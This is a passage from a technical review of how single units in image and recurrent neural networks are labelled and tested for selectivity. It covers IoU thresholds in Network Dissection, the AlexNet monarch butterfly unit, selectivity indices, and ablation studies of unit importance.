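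IoU therefore can never exceed the lower of precision and recall. A unit with perfect precision and 4% recall scores 0.04, as does a unit with perfect recall and 4% precision. If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.04 means that 25 = 2 / precision − 1, so both are 2/26, or 7.7%. A unit can therefore be at the cut-off for "dog" when 92% of its mask lies outside dogs and it misses 92% of the dog area.

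The best units score much higher. The highest score among the examples that Bau and colleagues picture is 0.293, for a train unit in ResNet. If that unit's precision and recall were equal, both would be only 45%. Some of this shortfall comes from the coarse grid, which can't follow the outline of an object, so a low IoU does not always mean that the unit also responds to things other than trains.

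The invented dog example can be scored with IoU by using whole images in place of pixels and dropping the 0.5% threshold. Unit A, which fires on every dog and much else, has an IoU of 0.40, and unit B, which fires only on a few dogs, has 0.10. Like mutual information, IoU ranks A above B, the reverse of the selectivity index's order. But IoU would not always agree with saliency. A unit that fired on every image would have an IoU of 0.25 for dogs, higher than B's, although its activity would carry no information.

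### Why the size of the concept matters

The threshold in the second step prevents this last case by making every unit fire on 0.5% of the positions. It also makes the score independent of the arbitrary scale of a unit's activations, but it discards any real difference in strength. A unit that barely responds to anything gets a mask of the same total size as one that responds strongly, and a unit that is moderately active on half of all pixels looks as sparse as one that is inactive almost everywhere.

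Fixing the size of the mask also limits the IoU. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels, a mask of 0.5% can cover at most a tenth of it, so neither recall nor IoU can exceed 10%. The table gives the limit for concepts of different sizes, together with the precision and recall of a unit that only just reaches an IoU of 0.04.

| Share of pixels that show the concept | Highest possible IoU | Precision at 0.04 | Recall at 0.04 |
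|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2% | 0.25 | 19% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 4.0% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 4.0% |

The cut-off is therefore a different test for different concepts. For something large, such as a wall, it is a strict test of precision. For something small it is a lenient one, and the unit needs a good recall instead. No unit can be a detector for a concept that covers an eighth of the pixels or more. (These figures assume that the unit fires on 0.5% of the pixels in the images that count. For categories with labels on only some of the images, the share can be higher or lower, and the limits shift with it.)

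A unit is unlikely to pass the cut-off by chance. If it fired on a random 0.5% of pixels, its recall would be 0.5%, so its IoU could be at most 0.005, an eighth of the cut-off.

The limit keeps scores low for colours. Broden assigns one of eleven colour names to every pixel, so an average colour covers 9% of pixels and has a maximum IoU of 0.055. Zhou and colleagues varied the threshold and found that looser ones matched more units to colours, textures and large regions. At the strict threshold, one unit responded to paintings and another to horses, but at a loose threshold the best label for both was "brown". They prefer the strict threshold because it brings out what distinguishes the units. That is a fair reason, but both units also respond to brown things in general, and a label that describes only the top 0.5% of their activity leaves this out.

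La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) make the same criticism in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They propose dividing a unit's activations into several bands and explaining each band separately.

### One label for each unit

In the fifth step, a unit that passes the threshold for several concepts gets only the highest-scoring one as its label. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that one unit may detect several concepts. Their figure of dog detectors includes a GoogLeNet unit with an IoU of 0.152 that, according to the caption, also responds to horses. One of the aeroplane detectors responds to "white ellipsoids and jets".

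If a unit's mask is divided equally among twelve unrelated concepts, each covering 0.5% of the pixels, then precision and recall are both 1/12 for each concept, and the IoU is 1/23, or 0.043. The unit counts as a detector for all twelve, but the method would report just one. A unit divided equally between two such concepts, dogs and staircases for example, would score 0.33 for each, higher than any unit pictured in the 2017 paper.

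A high IoU limits how much of the unit's mask can lie outside the concept, but it can't show whether that part consists of scattered errors or a second concept. The label also doesn't guarantee the selectivity that defines a grandmother cell. Researchers confirmed this when they counted hits and false alarms for units that the method labels "bus".

### Concepts spread over several filters

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) made the first major reply in *Net2Vec*. They argue that a layer has far fewer filters than there are things to recognize, so it must represent at least some concepts with combinations of filters. They used Broden to probe an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each of 682 concepts, they learned a weight for every filter in a layer, added up the weighted masks, and compared the result with the best single filter on held-out images.

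The combination did at least as well as the best filter for 91.6% of concepts in the first layer and 75.7% in the fifth. On a second task, deciding whether the concept appears anywhere in the image, it did so for about 88% of concepts in the fifth layer. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training images, where the weights overfitted, or very small objects. Objects needed about 16 filters to reach the best segmentation, while materials and parts needed about 8.

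Unsurprisingly, a few hundred trained weights beat one filter, but single filters are still relevant. For 82% of concepts in the fifth layer, filters with a higher individual IoU also tended to have higher weights in the combination. The same filter was often the best one for several concepts, which bears more directly on selectivity. Filter 66 in the fifth layer, for instance, responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. "Animal torso" is a sensible description of it, but Broden has no such label.

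Fong and Vedaldi also measured IoU on each image separately. For "dog" and "train", the best single filter had an IoU of zero on many images that contained the concept, often because its activation never exceeded the threshold. These misses are not visible in the standard score, which adds up pixels across all images before dividing, so good overlap on some images makes up for none on others.

Net2Vec's own score has the opposite gap, because it counts only images that contain the concept. Firing on other images doesn't lower a filter's score, so the segmentation results show a good deal about misses but little about false alarms. The classification task fills part of this gap, since it includes images without the concept.

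### Labels made of several concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) still scores single units by IoU, but lets a label combine Broden concepts with AND, OR and NOT, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many such formulas to try them all, so the search starts with the best single concepts, extends each by one term, keeps the ten best formulas and repeats.

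They applied this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten terms. Unit 106's IoU rose from 0.05 with the label "bullring" to 0.17 with a formula that includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. Single labels had also made the units look more alike than they are. Fifteen units shared the label "pool table", and only 42% of labels were unique, but all were unique with formulas of up to ten terms.

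Some of the gain is automatic, because a search that may use more terms can always keep the shorter formula. The final IoU of 0.099 is also low. If precision and recall were equal, both would be 18%. One possible cause is that the search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) provides a method that is certain to find it.

Reading the formulas gave the more useful result for judging selectivity. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 31% were polysemantic and the other 69% had learned a meaningful combination. Some of these meaningful units combined obviously related concepts, such as different kinds of tower. Others combined things that only looked alike. One unit's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails, a feature Broden does not label. The 2017 method gives every unit a single label,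 so it can't distinguish these kinds of unit. People still have to decide which combinations are meaningful, and two readers could easily disagree about the rails.

A high score did not show that a unit was doing something sensible either. In the image network, predictions were more accurate on inputs that activated units with a high IoU (*r* = 0.31). In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was negative (*r* = −0.60). Its high-IoU units had learned crude shortcuts, such as treating the word "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. When Mu and Andreas changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly predicted a contradiction, as expected from the formula for the "nobody" unit.

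### Testing the scores themselves

By 2025, researchers were using many different scores to judge explanations of units, often without explaining their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 of these scores using two sanity checks. Both checks start with a unit and its correct concept. The first deletes half of the concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The second doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases.

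Their example is a unit that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" gets perfect precision, because everything that makes the unit fire is an animal. The label "dog" gets perfect recall, because the unit fires on every dog. Only "pet" gets an IoU of 1, while "dog" gets 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. (Oikarinen and colleagues use the words "precision" and "recall" the other way round, because they treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity.)

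Across eight sets of units in vision and language models, adding false labels lowered IoU for 99.8% of units and precision for none. Removing labels lowered IoU for 94% of units and recall for 46%. IoU was one of only five scores that passed both checks. The most common kind of evaluation is still to show people a unit's top images, which effectively measures only precision and so cannot distinguish a unit for pets from a unit for animals.

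A score that compares a unit's mean activation with and without the concept failed the first check. When a concept is rare, the inputs wrongly labelled as lacking it are far outnumbered by those that really lack it, so the difference hardly changes. The class selectivity index uses much the same two averages. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test it, but it should have the same weakness when there are many rare classes.

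These results support using IoU to choose between labels, though it was not the best of the five. On units whose correct concept the researchers knew, mostly in final layers, IoU was worse at separating right labels from wrong ones (0.81, where 1 is perfect) than the plain correlation between activation and concept (0.88). Oikarinen and colleagues think this is because IoU reduces activations to on and off, and no single threshold suits every unit. They also stress that passing is a minimum requirement. A December 2025 follow-up to this line of work, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, argues that the framework still lacks a rigorous theory.

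Neither check tests the 0.04 cut-off, which is still in use. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to 512 learned directions in a ResNet-18, each a combination of units, and counts 407 as interpretable, covering 269 concepts. The results also depend on the source of the masks. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces human annotations with masks from segmentation models that accept any concept as a word. For one band of activations, the mean IoU rose from 0.077 with human labels to 0.276 with the best of these models. Precision, the share of the units' activity that the labels covered, rose from 9% to 52%, while recall stayed at about 37%. A low score can therefore result from poor labels as well as from a unit that responds to no clear concept.

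All of these scores compare a unit's activity with what is in the input. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a unit's effect on the output equally important, but leave it outside their framework. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used ablation to study this effect in the units they had dissected. Two years earlier, other researchers had begun to remove selective units and measure the damage.

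## The monarch butterfly unit and the test of hits and false alarms

Looking only at the images that activate a unit most is an older practice than Network Dissection and takes less work. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) turned it into a measurement in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*. They took two AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet's object classes and the other on scenes. For each unit, they showed paid raters the 60 images with the highest activations, segmented to show the region that activated the unit. The raters wrote down what the images had in common, marked the ones that did not fit, and sorted the theme into one of six types, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

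About 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75% on these images, and a unit above this threshold counted as an object detector if its theme was an object. Like the top patches that Network Dissection's raters saw, these images don't show a unit's misses, because a unit whose top 60 images all show lamps may still fail to respond to most lamps.

Gale, Blything and colleagues checked how such units respond to everything else in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (2019), and extended the work in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). They ran the ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They then scored 5,210 units on several measures. The units came from conv5, the last convolutional layer, and from fc6 and fc7, the two fully connected layers above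 it. They used ImageNet's labels instead of asking raters, so a unit's precision was the largest share of its top 60 images belonging to any one class.

No unit in these layers was a grandmother cell, or "localist" unit, meaning one that responds more strongly to every image of one class than to any image outside that class. A few units came close on some measures but fell far short on others.

### One unit at three thresholds

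The clearest case is unit 1199 in fc6. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies. This precision of 0.98 makes it a monarch butterfly detector by the 75% criterion. Its class selectivity index is 0.92, so its mean activation on monarchs is about 24 times its mean on other images.

However, 1,182 of the dataset's 1,241 monarchs fall below the threshold set by the top 60. The most common activation for a monarch is zero, which occurs for 72 of them (5.8%). Gale and colleagues show photographs with zero, average and maximum activation, and the butterfly is easy to recognize in all of them.

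The table follows from their counts. Each row uses the same unit and the same activations, and only the threshold changes.

| Unit counts as firing on | Images | Monarchs among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its 60 strongest images | 60 | 59 | 98% | 4.8% |
| its 100 strongest images | 100 | 95 | 95% | 7.7% |
| any activation above zero | 124,802 | 1,169 | 0.9% | 94% |

With a high threshold, the unit is precise but misses nearly every monarch. With the lowest possible threshold, it finds nearly every monarch but also fires on more than 120,000 other images. Researchers could therefore describe the unit as selective by reporting only the first row, or as salient by reporting only the last.

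AlexNet can recognize some monarchs without this unit. The sample contains only correctly classified images, and the unit was at zero for 72 of the monarch images, so fixing it at zero would not change the network's output for those 72.

### Measures that count the misses

Gale and colleagues wanted measures that would show how many butterflies a unit missed. One of these, recall at perfect precision, is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from outside the class. A grandmother cell scores 1. Unit 255 in fc7, another monarch unit with a precision of 0.97, had the best score in the model, 0.08. At least one image of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

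Informedness combines recall with specificity, the share of images *without* the concept that stay below the threshold:

informedness = recall + specificity − 1

A unit that fires at random has an informedness of 0, because whatever it gains in recall it loses in specificity. A grandmother cell has an informedness of 1. Maximum informedness is a unit's highest value across all thresholds and classes. Unit 1199 scores 0.82 on this measure. Unit 3290, which also responds to monarchs, has the highest score, 0.91.

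Maximum informedness tends to favour salient units, whereas recall at perfect precision tends to favour selective ones. In the invented dog example, unit A fires on every dog and half of everything else, so its informedness is 1 + 0.5 − 1, or 0.5. Unit B fires on a tenth of the dogs and nothing else, so it scores 0.1. On recall at perfect precision, B still scores 0.1, but A scores 0 because no dog excites it more than the other images that make it fire. Gale and colleagues nevertheless present maximum informedness as a measure of selectivity. Across AlexNet's units, it correlated only weakly with precision (0.15) and with the class selectivity index (0.14).

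Recall at perfect precision is a very harsh standard because, with 720,295 images of other things, a single odd photograph can set the threshold. AlexNet's output layer has one unit for each class, and in the 2019 paper the goldfinch unit scored 8.4%, about the same as the best hidden unit. That was among the best scores in the output layer, where the average was around 5%. The unit scored this low even though it clearly stands for goldfinches, since it was trained to identify them.

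The output unit can work despite such a low score because AlexNet classifies each photograph by choosing the highest of its 1,000 class scores, without comparing goldfinch scores between photographs. A goldfinch with a modest goldfinch score is still classified correctly if its other scores are lower. The softmax function turns the scores for each image into probabilities that add up to 1, and after this step the same unit scored 95.2%. A hidden unit also works alongside thousands of others, so a score of 0.08 rules out a grandmother cell but is weak evidence that the unit has no particular role in recognizing monarchs.

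### Why most images above the threshold are not butterflies

In their 2020 paper, Gale and colleagues report that for both unit 1199 and unit 3290, over 99% of the images above the threshold that maximizes informedness were not monarchs. For any unit and its best class, the lowest share of images from outside the class was 96%.

The 99% is the share of non-monarchs among the images that make the unit fire, or 1 minus the precision. They call this the false-alarm rate, but they define that term as the share of images from outside the class that land above the threshold, or 1 minus the specificity. Since the unit's informedness is 0.82 and recall cannot exceed 1, the false-alarm rate by that definition is at most 0.18. Reading the 99% as the false-alarm rate would wrongly suggest that the unit fires on nearly every non-monarch image.

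The share of non-monarchs among the images above the threshold is so high mainly because monarchs make up only 0.17% of the images. An illustrative unit with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.92, which has the same informedness as unit 1199, would fire on 1,117 monarchs and on 57,624 (8%) of the 720,295 other images. About 98% of the images above its threshold would therefore not be monarchs. If half of the images were monarchs, the same unit would have a precision of 92% instead of about 2%.

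The published 99% looks slightly too high even when read this way. Unit 1199 doesn't activate for 5.8% of monarchs, so its recall is at most 0.942 at any threshold above zero. With an informedness of 0.82, its false-alarm rate is then at most about 0.12, and the share of non-monarchs is at most 98.7%. The same reasoning gives a limit of about 98% for unit 3290. The difference is small and doesn't affect the general point.

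Informedness also favours a low threshold. Each additional monarch above the threshold raises recall by 1/1,241, while each additional false alarm lowers specificity by only 1/720,295. Lowering the threshold therefore raises informedness as long as it adds fewer than 580 other images for each new monarch, so a threshold chosen to maximise informedness will admit many false alarms.

This doesn't make unit 1199 a butterfly detector in the everyday sense. When the illustrative unit fires, the chance that the image shows a monarch rises from 0.17% to 1.9%, so the image is still far more likely to show something else. Gale and colleagues suggest a moderate standard, under which a detector should, at some threshold, produce more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. For monarchs, at least 621 butterflies and a smaller number of other images would have to exceed the threshold, which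 means less than one false alarm per thousand non-monarchs. That threshold would have to lie between the second and third rows of the table. The top 60 images set too high a threshold to show whether a unit passes, and the point of maximum informedness sets one that is too low.

### A thousand classes and an index near 1

The class selectivity index has a different weakness in this setting, because units with low precision can still score high on it. In fc7, 1,487 of the 2,239 units had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. Unit 31 in fc7 had the highest index of any hidden unit, 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most strongly belonged to its favourite class. For unit 582 in fc6, which had an index of 0.93, the count was 1 in 100.

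Gale and colleagues also calculated the index for each unit's second-ranked class. If the index measured selectivity for a single class, this second value should have been much lower. In fc7 the averages were 0.848 for the top class and 0.831 for the second. Unit 0 in that layer scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw", but "orangutan" was the most common class among the images that activated it most strongly.

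An index of 0.81 means that the mean activation for a class is about ten times the mean for all other images. Many units are inactive on most images, which keeps the second mean low, and with a thousand classes, several can have means ten times as high. With only four classes, as in the dog example, two classes can't both do this. If one had ten times the average of the other three, the second could have at most three times that average, even if the remaining two were at zero. An index near 1 is therefore less impressive in a network with many classes and sparse units.

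Later work found similar disagreements. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not*, applied four established measures of face selectivity to one VGG-16 network that recognizes both faces and objects. One measure, which requires a unit to respond at least twice as strongly to faces as to other things, selected up to 20% of the units in a layer, while the other three selected at most 3%. When they scored whole feature maps instead of single positions, a different measure selected the most, up to 35%. With equal numbers of feature maps, however, the sets chosen by the four measures were about equally good for telling one person's face from another's.

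### The units labelled "bus"

AlexNet dates from 2012, and later networks may have better detectors, so Gale and colleagues took the units that Network Dissection had ranked highest for "bus" in three newer networks. ImageNet has three classes of bus (school bus, trolleybus and minibus), so they could count hits and false alarms for these units.

| Network | Trained on | Mean activation on buses | Mean on other images | Class selectivity index | Precision |
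|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 72.5 | 22.8 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| GoogLeNet | Places | 41.0 | 11.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| VGG-16 | Places | 157.6 | 15.2 | 0.82 | 0.53 |

On average, all three units respond more to buses than to other things. But none reaches the 75% precision that Zhou and colleagues required, and in the first network none of the images that produced the strongest responses came from a bus class. So two established methods for finding object detectors give conflicting results for the same units.

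Some of this gap may come from the images. Network Dissection's images have every object marked, while an ImageNet photograph has one label for the whole picture, so a response to a bus in the background of a street scene counts as a false alarm. ImageNet also contains many things that the dissection dataset lacks, and some of them may excite the unit more than buses do. If so, the label is still a poor description of the unit, because it holds only for the images used to choose it.

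### Asking people about synthetic images

Researchers also interpret units with activation maximization, which creates an image, rather than searching for one in a dataset, that activates a unit as much as possible. Gale and colleagues used a second network to generate 100 fairly realistic images for each unit. They showed the 100 images together and asked 333 people whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The training examples taught participants to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture.

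| Layer | "Yes" answers | Units with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, matches with the class of the unit's strongest image |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5 | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Fewer than 5% of the units in the two hidden layers produced images that people consistently saw as objects. Even for these units, the object people saw often differed from the one other measures suggested. People saw dogs in the images for unit 183 in conv5, and the real photograph that activated it most strongly was of a flat-coated retriever, but its top class by the class selectivity index was "monitor".

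These percentages are far below those from the earlier raters. In the scene network of Zhou and colleagues, 141 of the 256 units in the corresponding layer detected objects. The networks differ, and the scene network had more object units than the ImageNet one, but the method probably matters too. Every output unit stands for an object by design, but only 59% passed the test with synthetic images. If the images fail for 41% of the units with a known meaning, they will also fail for some hidden units that have one. But the drop from 59% to under 5% is too large for this to explain fully.

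Synthetic images hide misses too: even a clear picture of a butterfly leaves open how many real butterflies the unit ignores.

### An object or a feature of the object

One could reply that unit 1199 detects something smaller than a butterfly, such as an orange-and-black wing pattern. Not activating when the pattern is out of view, and activating when something else has similar markings, would then be correct behavior. The unit's low recall for "monarch" would be due to the wrong label. In the dog example, unit B likewise turned out to be a perfect detector once "spaniel" was added to the list of concepts.

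The original raters could have given this answer, since they were free to name any theme and "object" was only one of the six types, with object parts and textures among the others. Gale and colleagues replaced the raters' answers with ImageNet classes, which include "monarch" but no wing patterns, so they could test a unit only as a detector of whole classes. Zhou and colleagues had also found that several units often share an object. Six units detected lamps, each responding to a particular type, so any one of them would have low recall for lamps in general. Zhou and colleagues also took some account of misses by plotting precision against recall for their object units on a set of fully labelled scenes.

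Gale and colleagues accept part of this reply. They write that some units respond strongly to unknown features that are "weakly correlated with an object category", and that unit 1199 responds to features more common in monarchs than in other classes. But they object to calling such a unit an object detector.

In *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, Martin (2021), a co-author of the butterfly study, trained small networks on handwritten digits. The images of some digits had an added mark of four bright pixels near the top edge, in a different place for each digit. Out of 30,231 units, 12 reached a maximum informedness of 1, meaning that each separated one digit from all the others without error, and that digit always had a mark. The obvious explanation is that these units responded to the four pixels. By any of the measures above, such a unit could score as a perfect detector of the digit 7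 without responding to its shape.

Counting hits and false alarms therefore can't distinguish an object from a feature that always comes with it. It can test whether a proposed feature fits, if someone labels that feature. For unit 1199, this would mean marking the wing pattern in a new set of photographs, including monarchs with closed wings and other orange-and-black insects, and counting again. Without that step, the reply is too easy to make, because one can always imagine a feature that is present in exactly the images that made the unit fire.

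### Fully selective units in small recurrent networks

The Bristol group knew from earlier work that fully selective units can exist. In *Neural Networks Learn Highly Selective Representations*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014) trained a recurrent network, which feeds its earlier activity back into itself, to hold several words in memory at once. The network developed localist units for letters and whole words, and it had more of them when it had to hold more words at once.

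One proposed explanation for why AlexNet has no units that each stand for a complete item is that it doesn't face the "superposition catastrophe". Four units that stand for "triangle", "square", "top" and "bottom" can describe one shape and its position. When two shapes are present, all four units are active, whether the triangle is above the square or below it. A separate unit for each complete item avoids this ambiguity. On this account, AlexNet has no such units because it processes one image at a time and never has to keep several apart.

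In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), the same researchers studied a similar network with 200 hidden units, which recalled lists of three-letter words. Their selectivity score was the smallest gap in activation between any word with a given letter and any word without it, so every score above zero means perfect separation. When trained on lists drawn from 300 words, the network developed units with a score above 0.5 for 14 of the 30 letters. Unit 18, for example, was active for words with a "k" and almost inactive for the rest. Training on single words produced no selective units, and neither did training on lists from a vocabulary of only 30 words, so having to hold several words was not enough by itself to produce them.

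The comparison with AlexNet is loose. Gale and colleagues admit that the size of the networks could explain the difference. Detecting a letter was also much easier for a single unit than detecting a monarch. Each letter already had its own input unit, so a hidden "k" unit only had to pass on one number, whereas no single pixel represents a monarch. The "k" unit had to separate 100 words from 900 others, while a monarch unit has to separate 1,241 images from 720,295.

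This explanation is in doubt because Martin tried to reproduce the 2014 result and found that greater pressure from superposition did not increase the number of highly selective units. The 2015 team had repeated its simulations five times with consistent results, so the effect may depend on details of the set-up.

The 2015 study also included a small ablation experiment. Removing a letter's selective unit made the network fail, on average, on only 25% of words with that letter, and it almost never failed on other words. A unit's selectivity score was a poor predictor of the damage. Removing one "i" unit with a score of 0.99 caused no failures, while removing another with a score of 0.42 made the network fail on every word with an "i". Redundancy could explain why the first unit was dispensable, but the only unit selective for "x", with a score of 0.86, was dispensable too.

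## Removing selective units and measuring the loss in overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed, using image networks with thousands of units. They got much the same result as the Bristol group, but other researchers soon disputed what the experiment showed.

Morcos and colleagues first asked why some networks do well on new images while others only memorize their training images. They trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can learn only by memorizing them, and then removed units in random order. Accuracy fell faster than in networks trained on the true labels. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled images, and the five that did best on new images withstood the removals better than the five that did worst. They summarized the results using the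 area under the curve of accuracy against units removed, a measure that *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses. If good networks depend little on any single unit, the selective units that researchers label might not matter much.

### Three networks and one way to remove a unit

The first of the three networks classifies handwritten digits from MNIST and has two hidden layers of 128 units. The second sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes and has 2,816 feature maps in 11 convolutional layers. The third is a 50-layer ResNet trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet.

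Morcos and colleagues removed one unit or one whole feature map at a time and measured how much the loss rose on the test images. The loss, which training minimizes, is low when the network gives the right class a high probability.

They fixed the removed units at zero because, in the CIFAR-10 network, this lowered accuracy less than fixing them at their average activation. A likely reason is that a selective ReLU unit outputs zero for most images, so fixing it at its average adds a weak false signal for the class it selects for to all of those images.

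If a unit outputs 5 for every image, replacing its output with its average changes nothing. Replacing it with zero removes a constant that the next layer adjusted to during training, so the unit can look important even though it carries no information. Zeroing may therefore overstate the importance of unselective units, and all the comparisons with selectivity used zeroing.

### Selectivity hardly predicted the damage

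On MNIST, the Spearman rank correlation (which ranges from −1 to 1) between a unit's class selectivity index and the loss in accuracy from removing it was 0.095. Many highly selective units had almost no effect on accuracy when removed. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to be less important. In the ImageNet network, removing selective feature maps did no more harm than removing others.

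Depth alone could produce a negative correlation between selectivity and damage, because selectivity rose towards the later layers of the two convolutional networks, while removing units did more damage in the early layers. Morcos and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation separately for each layer of these networks. Most of the negative relationship came from the early layers, and in later layers selectivity and damage were unrelated.

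Mutual information predicted the loss in accuracy little better than the selectivity index did, although it showed some relationship to that loss in the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

Networks trained with batch normalization had feature maps that were less selective but carried more mutual information about the classes, and these networks lost much less accuracy when units were removed. Morcos and colleagues took this as a hint that concentrating information about one class in one unit is not beneficial. The evidence is only suggestive, because batch normalization also changes much else about training.

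Finally, they compared each filter's selectivity with the size of its weights, measured as the sum of their absolute values. Research on pruning had found that removing filters with small weights does little harm to accuracy, so they reasoned that if selectivity predicted harm, selective filters should have large weights. Selectivity and weight size were unrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively related in the CIFAR-10 network. This is weaker evidence than removing the filters and measuring the loss in accuracy, since two measures can each have a correlation of 0.7 with that loss and none with each other.

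*Much Easier Said Than Done* (Hayne, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) later compared selectivity and importance in four ImageNet networks. The units that linear probes ranked as most selective only partly overlapped with the units whose removal reduced accuracy.

### Why a ratio need not track the damage

For a unit that feeds directly into a linear output layer, we can calculate exactly what its removal does. The score for class *c* is

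score of *c* = *b* + Σ *w* × *a*

where the sum runs over the units in the last hidden layer, *a* is a unit's activation, *w* is its outgoing weight to class *c*, and *b* is a constant. Fixing one unit at zero removes one term from the sum, so the score changes by −*w* × *a*. The selectivity index reflects neither the outgoing weights nor the scale of the activations. Two units can have the same index even if one changes the scores a hundred times as much as the other.

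The invented dog example shows how weakly a unit's selectivity is related to the accuracy lost by removing it. Suppose units A and B feed four class scores, for dog, cat, car and tree. B has an index of 1 and fires on 25 of the 1,000 images, all of them dogs. Zeroing it changes nothing on the other 975 images, so it can reduce accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, however large B's outgoing weights are. A has an index of only 0.33 but fires on 625 images, so zeroing it could reduce accuracy by up to 62.5 points. But if A has the same outgoing weight to all four classes, zeroing it lowers all four scores equally, so their order and the accuracy stay the same.

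The limit on B applies in any layer, because fixing a unit at zero has no effect on images for which it is already zero. If a unit fires for only one of ten equally common classes, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. With a thousand classes, the limit is 0.1 points. The loss function has no such limit, but it is also averaged over all images, which dilutes damage to one class in the same way. Measures of overall performance are therefore biased against very selective units. For this reason, other researchers soon measured the damage class by class.

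### What Morcos and colleagues concluded

Morcos and colleagues conclude that class selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance and that very selective units may even be harmful. They warn that trying to understand a network through its selective units, or through synthetic images that excite single units, "may be misleading". In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) tell a general audience that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

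A correlation near zero means that selective units are about as important as the others, and in these networks most units of either kind could be removed individually with little loss in accuracy. The result counts against studying selective units on the assumption that they contribute most to accuracy, but it doesn't affect whether a unit's label is correct.

Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as edges or textures, and they leave open whether their results also hold for feature selectivity.

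### The redundancy objection

Removing a single unit can also lead researchers to conclude wrongly that its signal doesn't matter. If two units always have the same activation, removing one may have little effect on accuracy because the other still carries the signal. Gross made the same point about having many grandmother cells for one grandmother.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that units could compensate for each other's loss in a tiny MNIST network with 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing two units together often reduced accuracy by more than the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. For one pair, the network still recognized more than half of the sixes after losing either unit, but failed on them after losing both.

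The same study is often cited in support of Morcos and colleagues. Removing unit 12 reduced accuracy by 44.5 points and ruined the recognition of four digits, while removing unit 19 reduced it by 11.6 points, mostly on the digit 1. Meyes and colleagues conclude that unit 19 is easier to interpret but not more important. But they call it selective because its *removal* affected one digit, not because its activity was confined to one, so the comparison does not test whether selective activity predicts damage. The limit described above also applies, since ones make up about 11% of the test images and removing a unit that affects only ones could hardly reduce overall accuracy by more than this.

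In a follow-up, *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) did measure how selective each unit's activity was, using the index of Morcos and colleagues. They trained three small convolutional networks and mapped their units, placing those with similar activity close together. On these maps, the units most selective for a class were often not the ones most active for it, and neither group matched the units whose removal lowered accuracy on that class. They conclude that none of these measures alone is enough to show a unit's importance. The evidence is mostly visual, so it doesn't measure how much the groups differ.

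Redundancy alone can't explain the 2018 results, because unselective units can have backups too. Redundancy would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and accuracy loss only if selective units had more backups than unselective ones. Removing many units at once can test this, because it eventually removes the backups as well.

### Removing many units in order

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked the units of fully connected networks by several measures and removed them one after another, starting from either end of the ranking. If a measure indicates importance, removing the top units first should lower accuracy more than removing units at random, and removing the bottom units first should lower it less. They averaged each result over 35 to 50 networks.

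One of their measures was the mutual information between the class and whether a unit is active. When they ranked all the units of an MNIST network together, removing the least informative units reduced accuracy the most, especially if the network had been trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. This agreed with the findings of Morcos and colleagues.

Ranking the units within each layer separately reversed the result. Removing a layer's most informative units usually reduced accuracy the most. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Units in the second layer were more informative than those in the first, but also more redundant. The least informative units in the whole network were therefore mostly in the first layer, and removing them deprived the second layer of its input.

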